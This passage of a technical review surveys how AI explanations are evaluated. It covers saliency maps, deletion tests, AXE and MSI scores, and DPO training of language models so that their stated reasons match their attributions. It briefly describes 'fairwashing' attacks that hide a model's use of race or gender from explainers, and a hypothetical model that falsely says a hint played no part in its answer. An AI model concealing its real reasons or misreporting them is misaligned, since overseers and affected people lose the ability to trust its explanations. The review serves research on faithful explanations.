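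The evidence for Shepard's exponential curve in particular is weaker. The alternative Yang and colleagues tested treats similarities of 0.1 and 0.9 as equally good evidence for a label, which few people would expect to work. It did about as badly as ignoring the maps. This result supports the idea that belief falls as maps become less similar, but many other falling curves might fit equally well.

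The drawing instructions also differed by label. People outlined the object for the correct label, but for the alternative they marked what they thought the AI had looked at.

Readers seem to project their own views onto text models too. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 sentences from reviews. The colour of each word supposedly showed its importance to a model, but the colours were random. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, which they should have been able to do from the colour alone.

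Colour had by far the largest effect, but people also gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would matter. When Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with real integrated gradients, they found no significant effect of a word's meaning, so this bias may be small. Word length, which has nothing to do with beliefs about the task, had an effect in all three of their studies.

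### Plausible maps of a model that reasons oddly

Some researchers require explanations to agree with readers' expectations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists plausibility as a desirable property, partly because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. For saliency maps, a plausibility axiom would require a small distance between the AI's map and the one the reader would draw.

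Yang and colleagues' own formula shows the danger. Suppose the AI correctly labels the photograph "toaster", but only because of a watermark in the corner. A faithful map highlights the watermark alone. It has nothing in common with either of the reader's maps, so belief in "toaster" stays at 0.8. A false map that highlights the toaster matches the reader's map exactly and raises that belief to

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2\,e^{-2}} \approx 0.97.$$

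The false map scores better on plausibility and on a seemingly much more objective test of whether people can predict the AI's label. Neither score would lead anyone to discover the watermark.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that what people already know is independent of the model, so an explanation's agreement with it carries no information about how the model works. An edge detector, for instance, can draw a convincing outline of an object without using the model. In a similar example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a separate program learns to write text explanations from human-written ones. Its explanations may be plausible, but nothing guarantees that they describe the model whose decisions they are supposed to explain.

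A plausibility axiom would do the most harm when a model reasons in ways people do not expect, which is when they most need an explanation. The harm may also grow over time. If the gradient maps of Linsley and colleagues are roughly right, more accurate classifiers rely on features that people would not choose, so the axiom would reject more of the faithful maps.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. People sometimes explain things to persuade, but someone who asks why an AI made a decision wants to understand the decision, not be convinced it was right.

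A faithful map can still mislead people when it surprises them. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) argues that when an explanation conflicts with a reader's strong belief, the reader focuses on the conflicting feature over the others. The reader may then give that feature too much weight. A radiologist who sees a watermark highlighted might conclude that the model uses only the watermark, even if it also uses the lungs.

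Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, define coherence in a way that is less open to abuse. They call an explanation coherent if what a reader infers from it about the AI doesn't conflict with the AI's behaviour in other cases. Somebody who sees the false map will expect the label to stay the same when the watermark is removed. The label changes, so the map is not coherent.

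This kind of coherence favors faithful explanations only to the extent that someone looks for contradictions. Jacovi and colleagues accept this and suggest agreeing on how much effort to put into the search. If every photograph in the search has the watermark, the search would not expose an explanation that omits it.

### Choosing maps with a model of the reader

Knowing how people misread maps could also help researchers choose maps from which people infer the truth. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presents a formula for this, called Bayesian Teaching. If Θ is what the reader should conclude, the probability of choosing the explanation e is

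$$P_T(e \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid e)\,P(e)}{\sum_{e'} P_L(\Theta \mid e')\,P(e')}.$$

P_L(Θ | e) is the probability that the reader will conclude Θ after seeing e. P(e) is the weight of e before taking the reader into account. The formula therefore gives more weight to explanations that are more likely to lead the reader to the intended conclusion.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, tested explanations chosen in this way. Participants again guessed which of two labels an AI had given to a picture. One group saw no explanation. Another saw helpful example pictures, with saliency maps on both the examples and the picture in question. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses:

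| | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| AI was wrong | 32.5 | 44.0 |
| All pictures | 49.8 | 55.0 |

The explanations helped people notice the AI's mistakes and made them somewhat too suspicious when it was right. The overall gain depends on how often the AI is wrong, and here it was wrong on two thirds of the pictures. If these effects stayed the same, the explanations would lower the overall share of correct guesses for any AI that is right more than about 64% of the time. They could still be worthwhile if missing a mistake is worse than a false alarm.

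This is only indirect evidence for using a psychological theory to choose maps. In both this study and the 2022 study, the formula for the maps used a neural network as the "reader". The maps came from hiding random parts of a picture and recording which visible parts led the network to the AI's label. The 2022 study tested the theory on finished maps and did not use it to select them.

Using the theory to select explanations would need a safeguard. In the earlier example of the photograph that the AI labelled "quill", let Θ be that label. The faithful map, which includes the background, brings the reader's belief in "quill" to 0.50, while an exaggerated map that shows only the thin object brings it to 0.65. If both maps have the same weight P(e), Bayesian Teaching chooses the exaggerated one 56% of the time, although it leaves out the background that the model used.

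Setting P(e) to zero for unfaithful maps would prevent this. Choosing a more demanding Θ, such as "hiding the background would change the label", would also help, because readers would then have to learn what the model uses and not just what it decided. Both changes require an independent test of faithfulness, so the theory of the reader cannot replace that test.

The theory also relies partly on human-made explanations. Yang and colleagues needed drawings from 137 people to predict how readers would interpret maps of 89 photographs, and they name this as an obstacle to wider use. The drawings describe the reader and do not serve as correct answers for the AI, so they could also help predict how people would interpret another model's maps of the same photographs.

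Schuff and colleagues found an easier way to improve what people infer. Replacing coloured words with bar charts removed the effect of word length. They also adjusted the colours to compensate for people's tendency to over- or underestimate importance, which reduced a drift in the ratings during the experiment. In these cases, a model of the reader affects only how the attributions are displayed, so they remain as faithful as before.

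### Choosing among true explanations

Preferences are also safer when they only decide between explanations that are already known to be true. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, take this approach to explanations of how a decision could have been different. They state nine axioms and show that these lead to five types of explanation. Their example is a model that recommends where to take a friend, depending on the weather and the friend's favourite activity:

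| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

If the answer on a hot day is "beach", one explanation is "if it were not hot, the answer would be different", which Amgoud and Cooper call a necessary reason. A sufficient reason names a new value instead, as in "if it were mild, the answer would be different".

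Now suppose it is freezing and the friend likes reading, and the model therefore recommends the cinema. It would still recommend the cinema if the weather changed to mild, if the activity changed to climbing, or if the two changed to mild and skiing. There is therefore no necessary reason for the recommendation, but there is a sufficient one, because the model would not recommend the cinema if it were hot. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always give an answer, mention only features of the case itself, and guarantee that every change to those features alters the decision.

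They then compare the types by what people are thought to want, especially concise explanations, and conclude that necessary reasons suit people better where they exist. For the hot day with a friend who likes climbing, there is one necessary reason, which holds for every beach decision, and there are eight sufficient reasons. The difference is smaller than it looks, because six of the eight are complete descriptions of other cases that already include "mild" or "freezing".

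Amgoud and Cooper argue for this conclusion but did not test it on users. It also conflicts with a finding they cite from the psychologist Ruth Byrne, that people affected by a decision often want to know how to get a better one. A rejected applicant learns more from being told "with an income of $35,000 you would have qualified" than from being told that their present income was the reason. The first explanation gives a sufficient reason and the second a necessary one, but both are true statements about the model.

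Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, likewise begin with what people want to know. They sort the questions that a saliency map can answer by whether the question names an alternative, and by whether it concerns a single class or a group of classes:

| | Single class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative | Why a husky? | Why a dog? |
| With an alternative | Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | Why a car and not a truck? |

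An attribution map can be faithful and still mislead someone who has a different question in mind from the one it answers. For example, fur may help explain why the model classified a picture as a dog without explaining why it predicted a husky and not another breed.

Linearity gives a simple way to answer the questions that name an alternative. Suppose four legs contribute 3 points to the husky score and 3 to the shih-tzu score, while blue eyes contribute 2 points to the husky score and none to the shih-tzu score. The attributions for the difference between the scores are 0 for the legs and 2 for the eyes. If the method satisfies completeness, the attributions sum to the difference between the scores minus that difference at the baseline. The reader's interest determines which output to explain, and the axioms still constrain the answer.

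Elisha and colleagues adapted existing methods to the different questions and tested them by hiding the highlighted pixels. Integrated gradients did worst of the five methods they tried on convolutional networks. The researchers did not test whether people ask these questions in practice or understand the resulting maps better.

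## Scoring explanations by principles instead of reference answers

Elisha and colleagues scored their maps by hiding the highlighted pixels, the usual test when nobody has a reference explanation. Researchers need only the model and the map, so they can run the test on any number of images. But, as Sundararajan and colleagues objected, the result also depends on how the model handles images with hidden pixels.

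### Deletion tests and unfamiliar inputs

The deletion test blackens the pixels of an image, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's probability for its original answer after each step. The score is the area under this probability curve, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that a picture shows a duck. One map ranks the head first, then the body, the water and the sky, and blackening these in turn lowers the probability to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for an area of 0.30. A map with the reverse order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, for an area of 0.65. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

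A large drop in score after deleting an input can be misleading. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by the income on their payslips, but gives a score of 0 if that figure differs from the income on their bank statements by more than 2. The two figures nearly always agree for real applicants. If both are 6, setting either one to 0 lowers the score from 6 to 0. The deletion test therefore rates them as equally important, because of a rule that affects hardly any real applicant. Few networks contain such a simple rule, but training does little to control what a network does with inputs unlike its training data.

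With images, the result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a comparison in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement.

One remedy, ROAR, deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training images and retrains the model, so that it is used to seeing images with missing pixels. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, object that this takes a lot of computation and cannot score an individual explanation. ROAR also tests a different model from the one being explained. If the lender deletes the payslip figures and retrains, the new model can use the bank statements and do just as well, so the payslips look unimportant even if the original model relied on them. Developers can instead include inputs with parts removed in the model's original training, as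 with the language model Steerling-8B.

### AXE

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid altered inputs altogether. They propose three principles for scoring explanations of tabular data:

- Local contextualization: the score should allow the best explanation to differ from one input to another.
- Model relativism: it should allow the best explanation to differ from one model to another.
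- On-manifold evaluation: it should not depend on what the model does with inputs unlike the real data.

Treating a region that people have marked in an image as the correct explanation for every model violates the second principle. Adding noise to features and measuring how the output changes violates the third. Rawal and colleagues examine two scores of this kind. PGI measures how much the output changes when noise is added to the important features, and PGU does the same for the unimportant ones.

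They also show that many noise-based scores favour particular attributions by definition. Such a score treats the attributions as the slopes of a linear approximation to the model and measures the approximation's error at noisy copies of the input, so the attributions that minimise this error always score best. With squared error and Gaussian noise, these are LIME's attributions, which approach the gradient as the noise shrinks.

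Their own score, AXE, measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output:

1. For one input, keep the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the k inputs in the data set that are most similar on those n features.
3. Predict the model's output for this input from its outputs for those k neighbours.
4. Repeat for every input, using the features that its own explanation ranks highest. The score is the share of correct predictions.

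The input has to be left out of its own neighbours, although this isn't in the published algorithm. Otherwise a single neighbour would nearly always give the right answer.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate the procedure with four clusters of points, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. At the point (2, 2), the model outputs 1. If an explanation ranks x₁ first, the neighbours are points with x₁ near 2, which come from the two clusters on the right. The model outputs 1 for all of them, so the prediction is correct. If an explanation ranks x₂ first, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters. The model outputs 1 for about half of them and 0 for the rest, so the prediction is no better than chance.

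PGI has trouble with the same point because the output changes only if the noise moves x₁ by more than 2. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, this happens about 3 times in 100,000, so both explanations score almost 0. With a standard deviation of 2, it happens 16% of the time, but many of the noisy points lie between or beyond the clusters, where there are no real data.

The main experiment concerns "fairwashing", or making a discriminatory model look fair. Rawal and colleagues used an existing attack in which a model decides by race or gender on realistic inputs but by an innocuous feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explanations name the innocuous feature. They built ten such models from one credit data set and two criminal justice data sets, and scored explanations that named either the protected feature or an innocuous one.

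AXE ranked the correct explanation first for all ten models. Explanations naming the protected feature scored between 0.955 and 1, and those naming an innocuous one between 0.680 and 0.765. PGI gave the right order for seven models and PGU for three. In a separate comparison of seven attribution methods, PGI and PGU also gave random attributions particularly high ranks.

This is good evidence that AXE resists this attack, but the test suits it unusually well. The models' decisions about real people depend on a single feature, which therefore predicts them almost perfectly.

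AXE has more trouble with correlated features, because it measures whether a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. If postcode closely follows race, an explanation that names postcode will score almost as well as one that names race, even if the model doesn't use postcode. Likewise, AXE cannot tell the lender's payslips from the bank statements. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) recommends AXE for distinguishing models that perform similarly. But if two models give the same outputs on the whole data set, AXE gives any explanation the same score for both, even if they use different features.

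The third principle causes this. When two features always agree in the real data, only an input in which they disagree can show which one the model uses, though a small disagreement may be enough. In the lender's case, lowering the payslip figure from 6 to 5.5 lowers the score by 0.5, while lowering the bank figure by the same amount changes nothing. Both inputs are close to the real data, so a modest intervention identifies the feature the model uses, which AXE and full deletion both fail to do.

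Lopsided decisions are another problem. If a lender approves 95% of applicants, most neighbours of any applicant will have been approved, whichever feature defines them. With enough neighbours, even an explanation that names an irrelevant feature will score about 0.95.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) also starts from the idea that a good explanation should let us predict the model. It notes that several widely used deletion-style scores rank explanations wrongly even for transparent models, where the correct ranking is known.

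### Training on a score

Singh and colleagues keep the deletion test for images but add a penalty for highlighting too much. Their score, MSI, uses a map with values between 0 and 1 and a threshold α that separates important pixels from the rest:

$$\text{MSI} = \tfrac12\big[(S_{>\alpha} - S_{\le\alpha}) + (A_{\text{show}} - A_{\text{hide}})\big] - m.$$

The first difference compares the model's accuracy when given only the important pixels with its accuracy when given only the rest. The second compares A_show with A_hide within the important pixels. A_show is the average accuracy as the threshold rises from α to 1 and only pixels above it stay visible. A_hide is the average accuracy when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first. The last term, m, is the share of the image marked as important.

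They compare two maps of a handwritten digit, one tight and one covering most of the picture. The deletion and insertion metrics give the two maps nearly the same scores, and so does MSI without its penalty (0.864 and 0.868). The penalty subtracts the fraction of the image each map marks, 25% for the tight map and 89% for the broad one, which lowers their final MSI scores to 0.617 and −0.019.

However, a smaller map isn't always more faithful. If a model uses the whole picture, a faithful map will have a poor MSI, and Singh and colleagues accept that a score near 0 doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is bad.

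MSI cannot serve directly as a training loss. A pixel is either above the threshold or below it, and an answer is either right or wrong, so a tiny change to the map usually changes nothing and the derivative is zero. Singh and colleagues replace each step with something smooth. They multiply every pixel by its map value instead of keeping or removing it. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error, replaces accuracy, and the map's entropy, which is low when importance is concentrated in a few places, replaces its size. The loss becomes

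$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y, \hat y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}(M),$$

where M is the map, y the correct label, ŷ the model's prediction for the masked image, and λ the weight of the second term.

The loss trains a small network called LAX, which reads the model's internal features and draws a coarse map of 7 × 7 or 8 × 8 squares. The model itself stays fixed. At each step it classifies the masked image, and the error passes back through it to LAX. Nobody has to mark any regions. Here is how LAX compares with Grad-CAM, a common method that draws coarse maps from the gradients in a network's last convolutional layer:

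| Images | MSI, LAX | MSI, Grad-CAM | Deletion, LAX | Deletion, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial digits | 0.582 | 0.091 | 0.142 | 0.250 |
| Birds | 0.180 | −0.019 | 0.415 | 0.412 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.007 | −0.225 | 0.581 | 0.384 |

LAX has the higher MSI on all three data sets, but this is weak evidence that its maps are better, because training optimised them for a closely related measure. Deletion (lower is better) is a more independent test, on which LAX does clearly better on the digits, equally well on the birds and clearly worse on CIFAR-10.

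Singh and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to the many images that contain several regions, each enough for a correct answer. LAX finds one of these regions, and deleting it leaves the others. This is plausible, but the map would then be incomplete for anyone who wants to know everything the model relies on. Before the size penalty, LAX scores slightly below Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10 (0.345 versus 0.374), so its whole advantage in MSI comes from marking less of the image.

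Because y is the correct label, LAX learns to find regions that lead the model to that label, even when the model's own answer is wrong. If a model calls a husky a wolf because of the snow, the loss rewards a map that hides the snow, which would conceal the reason for the mistake. Training LAX on the model's own answers would avoid this.

Optimising a score can also exploit the unfamiliar inputs that make deletion tests hard to interpret. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes optimising maps directly for the insertion curve, then inspecting the network's internal computation. A high insertion score shows that the visible pixels are enough to produce the answer, but the network may compute that answer differently than it did for the full image. Even black inputs without any content can produce high confidence. The outline of the mask could be one cause, since a hole shaped like a 7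 may look like a 7.

Researchers who optimise a score therefore need to test the result with a different score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which optimises maps for insertion and deletion, also measures the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements, and adds a test that tracks the model's accuracy as regions are removed. These checks can expose a map that scores well with only one kind of replacement, but they all remove pixels and so still give the model unfamiliar inputs. AXE could also be optimised, because anyone can try every set of n features and pick one whose neighbours give the right answer.

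### Scores and usefulness to people

Even an independent score may not show which explanations help people. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured usefulness by how well people learned to predict a model. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of 723. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted, without maps, the model's answers for seven new images. Hiding the maps matters because a map could give away the answer without teaching anything about the model.

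The three tasks were to predict a model that told huskies from wolves by the background, one that classified leaves by details few people know, and one that often confused two species of fox. The table gives accuracy relative to a group that saw no maps, so 1 means no benefit:

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
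| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The benefit was significant for the top three methods on huskies and wolves, and for SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and plain gradients on leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Maps that showed eye-catching regions without using the model didn't help on huskies and wolves, so having something extra to look at doesn't explain the gains there.

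Deletion scores did not predict how useful the maps were. In the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores, and scores were no worse on the foxes, where maps did not help. Colin and colleagues suspect a slight negative relation, but six methods and about 30 people per group are too few to establish one. On leaves, most methods' deletion scores differed by only a few hundredths.

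Colin and colleagues found that the visual similarity of the two classes' highlighted regions was a better predictor. A map can show that the model relies on a fox's ears, but not which ear shape it responds to. If this is right, a more faithful map would not have helped with the foxes, because no attribution contains that kind of information.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared more scores in a study of 166 graduates in information technology. Each participant saw maps from one method (Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation). For each of 12 classes, they looked at three images with maps, estimated the classifier's accuracy on that class, and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly.

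The Grad-CAM group's accuracy estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. In all three groups, 37% to 40% of predictions about single images were wrong, not far from guessing. The groups reported similar trust and satisfaction. Yet guided backpropagation, which breaks the sensitivity axiom, did best on four of the seven mathematical scores, including deletion, where it scored 0.069 and the other two scored about 0.127.

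The differences between groups are small and may partly reflect presentation, since Grad-CAM's colours lay over the visible photograph, while guided backpropagation's maps had no photograph behind them. Every group saw maps, so the study cannot show whether any of the maps helped.

Kares and colleagues then tested whether people judged a class more accurately when its maps had better scores. In seven of the 12 significant associations, better scores went with worse judgments. For example, people did better with maps that changed more under small changes to the image, although maps are supposed to be robust to such changes. As expected, estimates were better when deletion scores were lower for guided backpropagation and LIME, and when maps overlapped more with the object for guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. All of these results are less certain than they look, because the analysis allowed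 for differences between participants but not between classes. With only 12 classes, a few that happened to be easy to judge could produce such patterns.

The two studies show that a good score is no substitute for testing an explanation on its users. They do not show that deletion is a bad measure of faithfulness, because a faithful map may be useless to the person who sees it. The need for user testing also applies to AXE. Its idea of predictiveness comes from such studies, but Rawal and colleagues did not test it on people.

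### Axioms for descriptions of internal mechanisms

Stated principles can also test explanations that are much more detailed than attributions. A mechanistic interpretation describes the steps by which a network computes its answer, in the form of a simple program. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, divide the network and the program into matching stages, and define translations between the network's activations and the program's concepts. They then state four axioms, each of which must hold for all but a small share of inputs:

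- Prefix equivalence: running the program up to any stage gives the same concepts as reading them from the network at that stage.
- Component equivalence: each stage of the program, given what the network had computed just before, gives the right next concepts.
- Prefix replaceability: replacing all the network's stages up to some point with the program's leaves the final answer unchanged.
- Component replaceability: the same holds when the program replaces a single stage.

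The first and third axioms are needed because errors too small to matter in one stage can add up across several stages. Checking the axioms requires only unlabelled inputs, so nobody has to know the correct description in advance.

Palumbo and colleagues applied them to a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "A or not B" can all be true at once. On problems with ten conditions and five variables, the network was right 99.76% of the time. By their account, the first layer groups the symbols into conditions, and 34 neurons in the second layer each respond to particular ways of setting the variables to true or false. The network outputs "yes" if any of these neurons is active.

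The grouping of symbols matched on every test input. For the neurons, they tried a simple description and a more detailed one. These are upper limits on the error rates, with 95% confidence:

| Description of the neurons | Wrong about which neurons are active | Final answer changes on replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Detailed | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple description is better if we judge only the final answer, but it is wrong about the neurons much more often. Deletion tests also measure only the output, so they could score the wrong explanation higher. The first column is a strict measure because a single wrong neuron out of 34 counts as an error.

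The low rates in the second column depend partly on how Palumbo and colleagues translate the program's concepts back into activations. They had to set active neurons to 2, well above the 0.5 threshold for counting as active. Without this amplification, replacing the neurons changed up to 13.5% of answers under the simple description and 24.9% under the detailed one.

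## Training language models so that their stated reasons match their attributions

People who use a language model rarely see attributions or a description of its neurons. They ask the model why it gave an answer, and it writes a reason that may be plausible without being faithful. Several groups have therefore fine-tuned already trained models to explain themselves more faithfully, whereas Steerling-8B was subject to conditions for faithfulness during pretraining.

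### Self-consistency

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) compares two attributions of the same prompt, one for the model's answer and one for the explanation it writes. If the word "sails" contributed most to the answer, it should also contribute strongly to the explanation, which is a form of self-consistency. Testing this requires no reference explanation of which words ought to matter, because both attributions come from the model.

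Parcalabescu and Frank consider agreement between the attributions for a model's answer and its explanation necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. One reason is that an attribution shows which words influenced an explanation, not what the explanation claims. Suppose a prompt contains the hint "my teacher believes the answer is A", and the model answers A because of it. The explanation "my teacher's opinion played no part" also depends heavily on the word "teacher", so the two attributions agree even though the explanation is false.

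Their measure, CC-SHAP, compares Shapley values and takes about four minutes per example, which is too slow for training. The score also hardly changed when a model wrote different explanations of the same answer, because the attributions stayed almost the same. Parcalabescu and Frank count this as robustness, but a score that hardly changes cannot show which explanation is better.

### From attributions to preference pairs

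Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, were the first to train models on such comparisons. They collected more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions and 428,000 explanations. CC-SHAP takes four minutes per explanation and would need over three years to process that many on one machine, so they used faster attribution methods.

The model first answers a question. It then receives the question together with its own answer, and writes five different explanations. For the answer and for each explanation, the quantity to attribute is the log-probability of the whole text y given the prompt x:

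$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where y_t is the text's t-th token (a word or part of one) and y_{<t} is everything before it. Each token of the question and the answer options gets a number for how much it contributed to this total.

Admoni and colleagues compute these numbers with LIME, using 500 masked copies of each prompt, and with layer integrated gradients, which applies integrated gradients to the vectors that represent the tokens. They use 25 points along the line for the second method, while Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

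They compare the attributions by their ranks. With m tokens, and dᵢ the difference between token i's rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation, the Spearman correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Here is an example with three words and two possible explanations:

| | sails | boat | morning | Spearman correlation with the answer | Cosine similarity to the answer |
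|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Explanation A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Explanation B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.46 |

For explanation A, "boat" and "morning" are swapped in the ranking, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The cosine similarity stays close to 1 because both words have small attributions. Admoni and colleagues prefer the Spearman correlation because it separates the five explanations more clearly.

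The explanation with the highest correlation and the one with the lowest form a preference pair, here A over B. Admoni and colleagues train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate model to score texts. For a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, the loss is

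$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 5, making A 10% more probable and B 10% less probable lowers the loss to 0.31. Admoni and colleagues set β between 5 and 9, so small changes are enough and the model stays close to the original.

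Attributions are needed only to choose the pairs. They don't appear in the loss, so training doesn't have to differentiate them, whereas training with the penalties of Erion and colleagues does.

### How much agreement improved

Admoni and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's Llama, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, or ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions. The table gives the average Spearman correlation on new questions from the same set. In the fourth column, the tuned model explains answers from the original model, and in the last column it explains its own answers.

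| Model and questions | Attribution method | Original model | Tuned explanations only | Tuned answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ECQA | LIME | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| 8B, ARC-Easy | LIME | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| 3B, ECQA | LIME | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| 3B, ARC-Easy | LIME | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.232 |
| 8B, ECQA | Integrated gradients | 0.425 | 0.427 | 0.437 |
| 8B, ARC-Easy | Integrated gradients | 0.456 | 0.468 | 0.471 |
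| 3B, ECQA | Integrated gradients | 0.367 | 0.372 | 0.419 |
| 3B, ARC-Easy | Integrated gradients | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.462 |

The gains are consistent but small, between 0.01 and 0.05 in the last column. Some of the percentages Admoni and colleagues report make them look larger. For example, the "92.6%" increase for the worst of five explanations on ARC-Easy is a change from −0.019 to 0.018. Accuracy on the questions changed by no more than 1.5%.

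Ordinary fine-tuning on the best explanations alone lowered the 8B model's average on ECQA from 0.182 to 0.107. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the contrast between better and worse explanations is essential. But it is strange that a model scores worse after imitating its own best explanations. The score may depend on something other than which explanations the model writes, such as how fine-tuning changes the attributions of similar text.

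Admoni and colleagues found that the gains carried over to harder science questions and to common-sense questions written to fool models. When a tuned model explained its own answers, the correlation rose by 0.015 to 0.026. Accuracy was less stable than on the original tasks. In the worst case it fell from 81.3% to 77.7%, a difference of only ten answers out of about 280.

The evidence from another model family is weak. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation for the worst explanation rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087, while the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232. Admoni and colleagues say the trends hold, but these numbers show no real improvement in the measure used for training.

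Admoni and colleagues also ran two checks for side effects of the training. Three graduate students rated the plausibility of 80 explanations, half of them from tuned models, on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the tuned ones. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that often elicit false answers, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.13 to +0.85 percentage points. Training therefore did no obvious damage to the explanations' plausibility or the models' factual accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that neither check tests faithfulness.

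### Dependence on the attribution method

The main objection to this approach is that agreement between two attributions is only as reliable as the attributions themselves. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a feature can affect a model's output and still get an attribution of zero. If a method misses a hint in the prompt when attributing both the answer and the explanation, the two attributions will agree about the hint even though the explanation leaves it out.

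The experiments support this objection. Admoni and colleagues trained models on pairs chosen with integrated gradients, then measured them again with LIME. Every average correlation changed by less than 0.005, compared with gains of 0.02 to 0.03 when they used LIME for both steps. They also found little transfer in the other direction, and conclude that each method captures a different notion of importance.

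More troubling, much of the ranking may be noise. On 10,880 ECQA questions, LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same explanation first about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree about as often on average, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement.

The scores are consistent with this. For the 8B model on ECQA, the average LIME correlation was 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best, a gap of 0.27. If LIME put 75 tokens in a random order each time, the gap between the best and worst of five would also be about 0.27. The average cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the largest attributions, ranged only from 0.077 to 0.087. So the explanations probably differ mainly in the order of tokens with small attributions, which are the hardest to estimate.

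Training on the pairs improved the scores on new questions, so the pairs can't be entirely noise. A control with randomly chosen pairs would have shown how much of this improvement came from the attributions.

Admoni and colleagues argue that training did not exploit the quirks of one method, because cosine similarity also improved even though they did not train on it. Its largest relative gain, 92.8%, was a rise from only 0.011 to 0.021. Cosine similarity is computed from the same attributions, so its improvement does not rule out that training exploited quirks of the attribution method.

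### Training on the most influential word

Doi and colleagues used attributions to write the explanations instead of choosing between them. As described earlier, they blanked out each word in turn to find the one with the most influence on the model's answer. They turned this word into explanations in three styles:

- Attribution names the word, such as "hate" for "I hate waking up early".
- Redaction repeats the text with that word blanked out.
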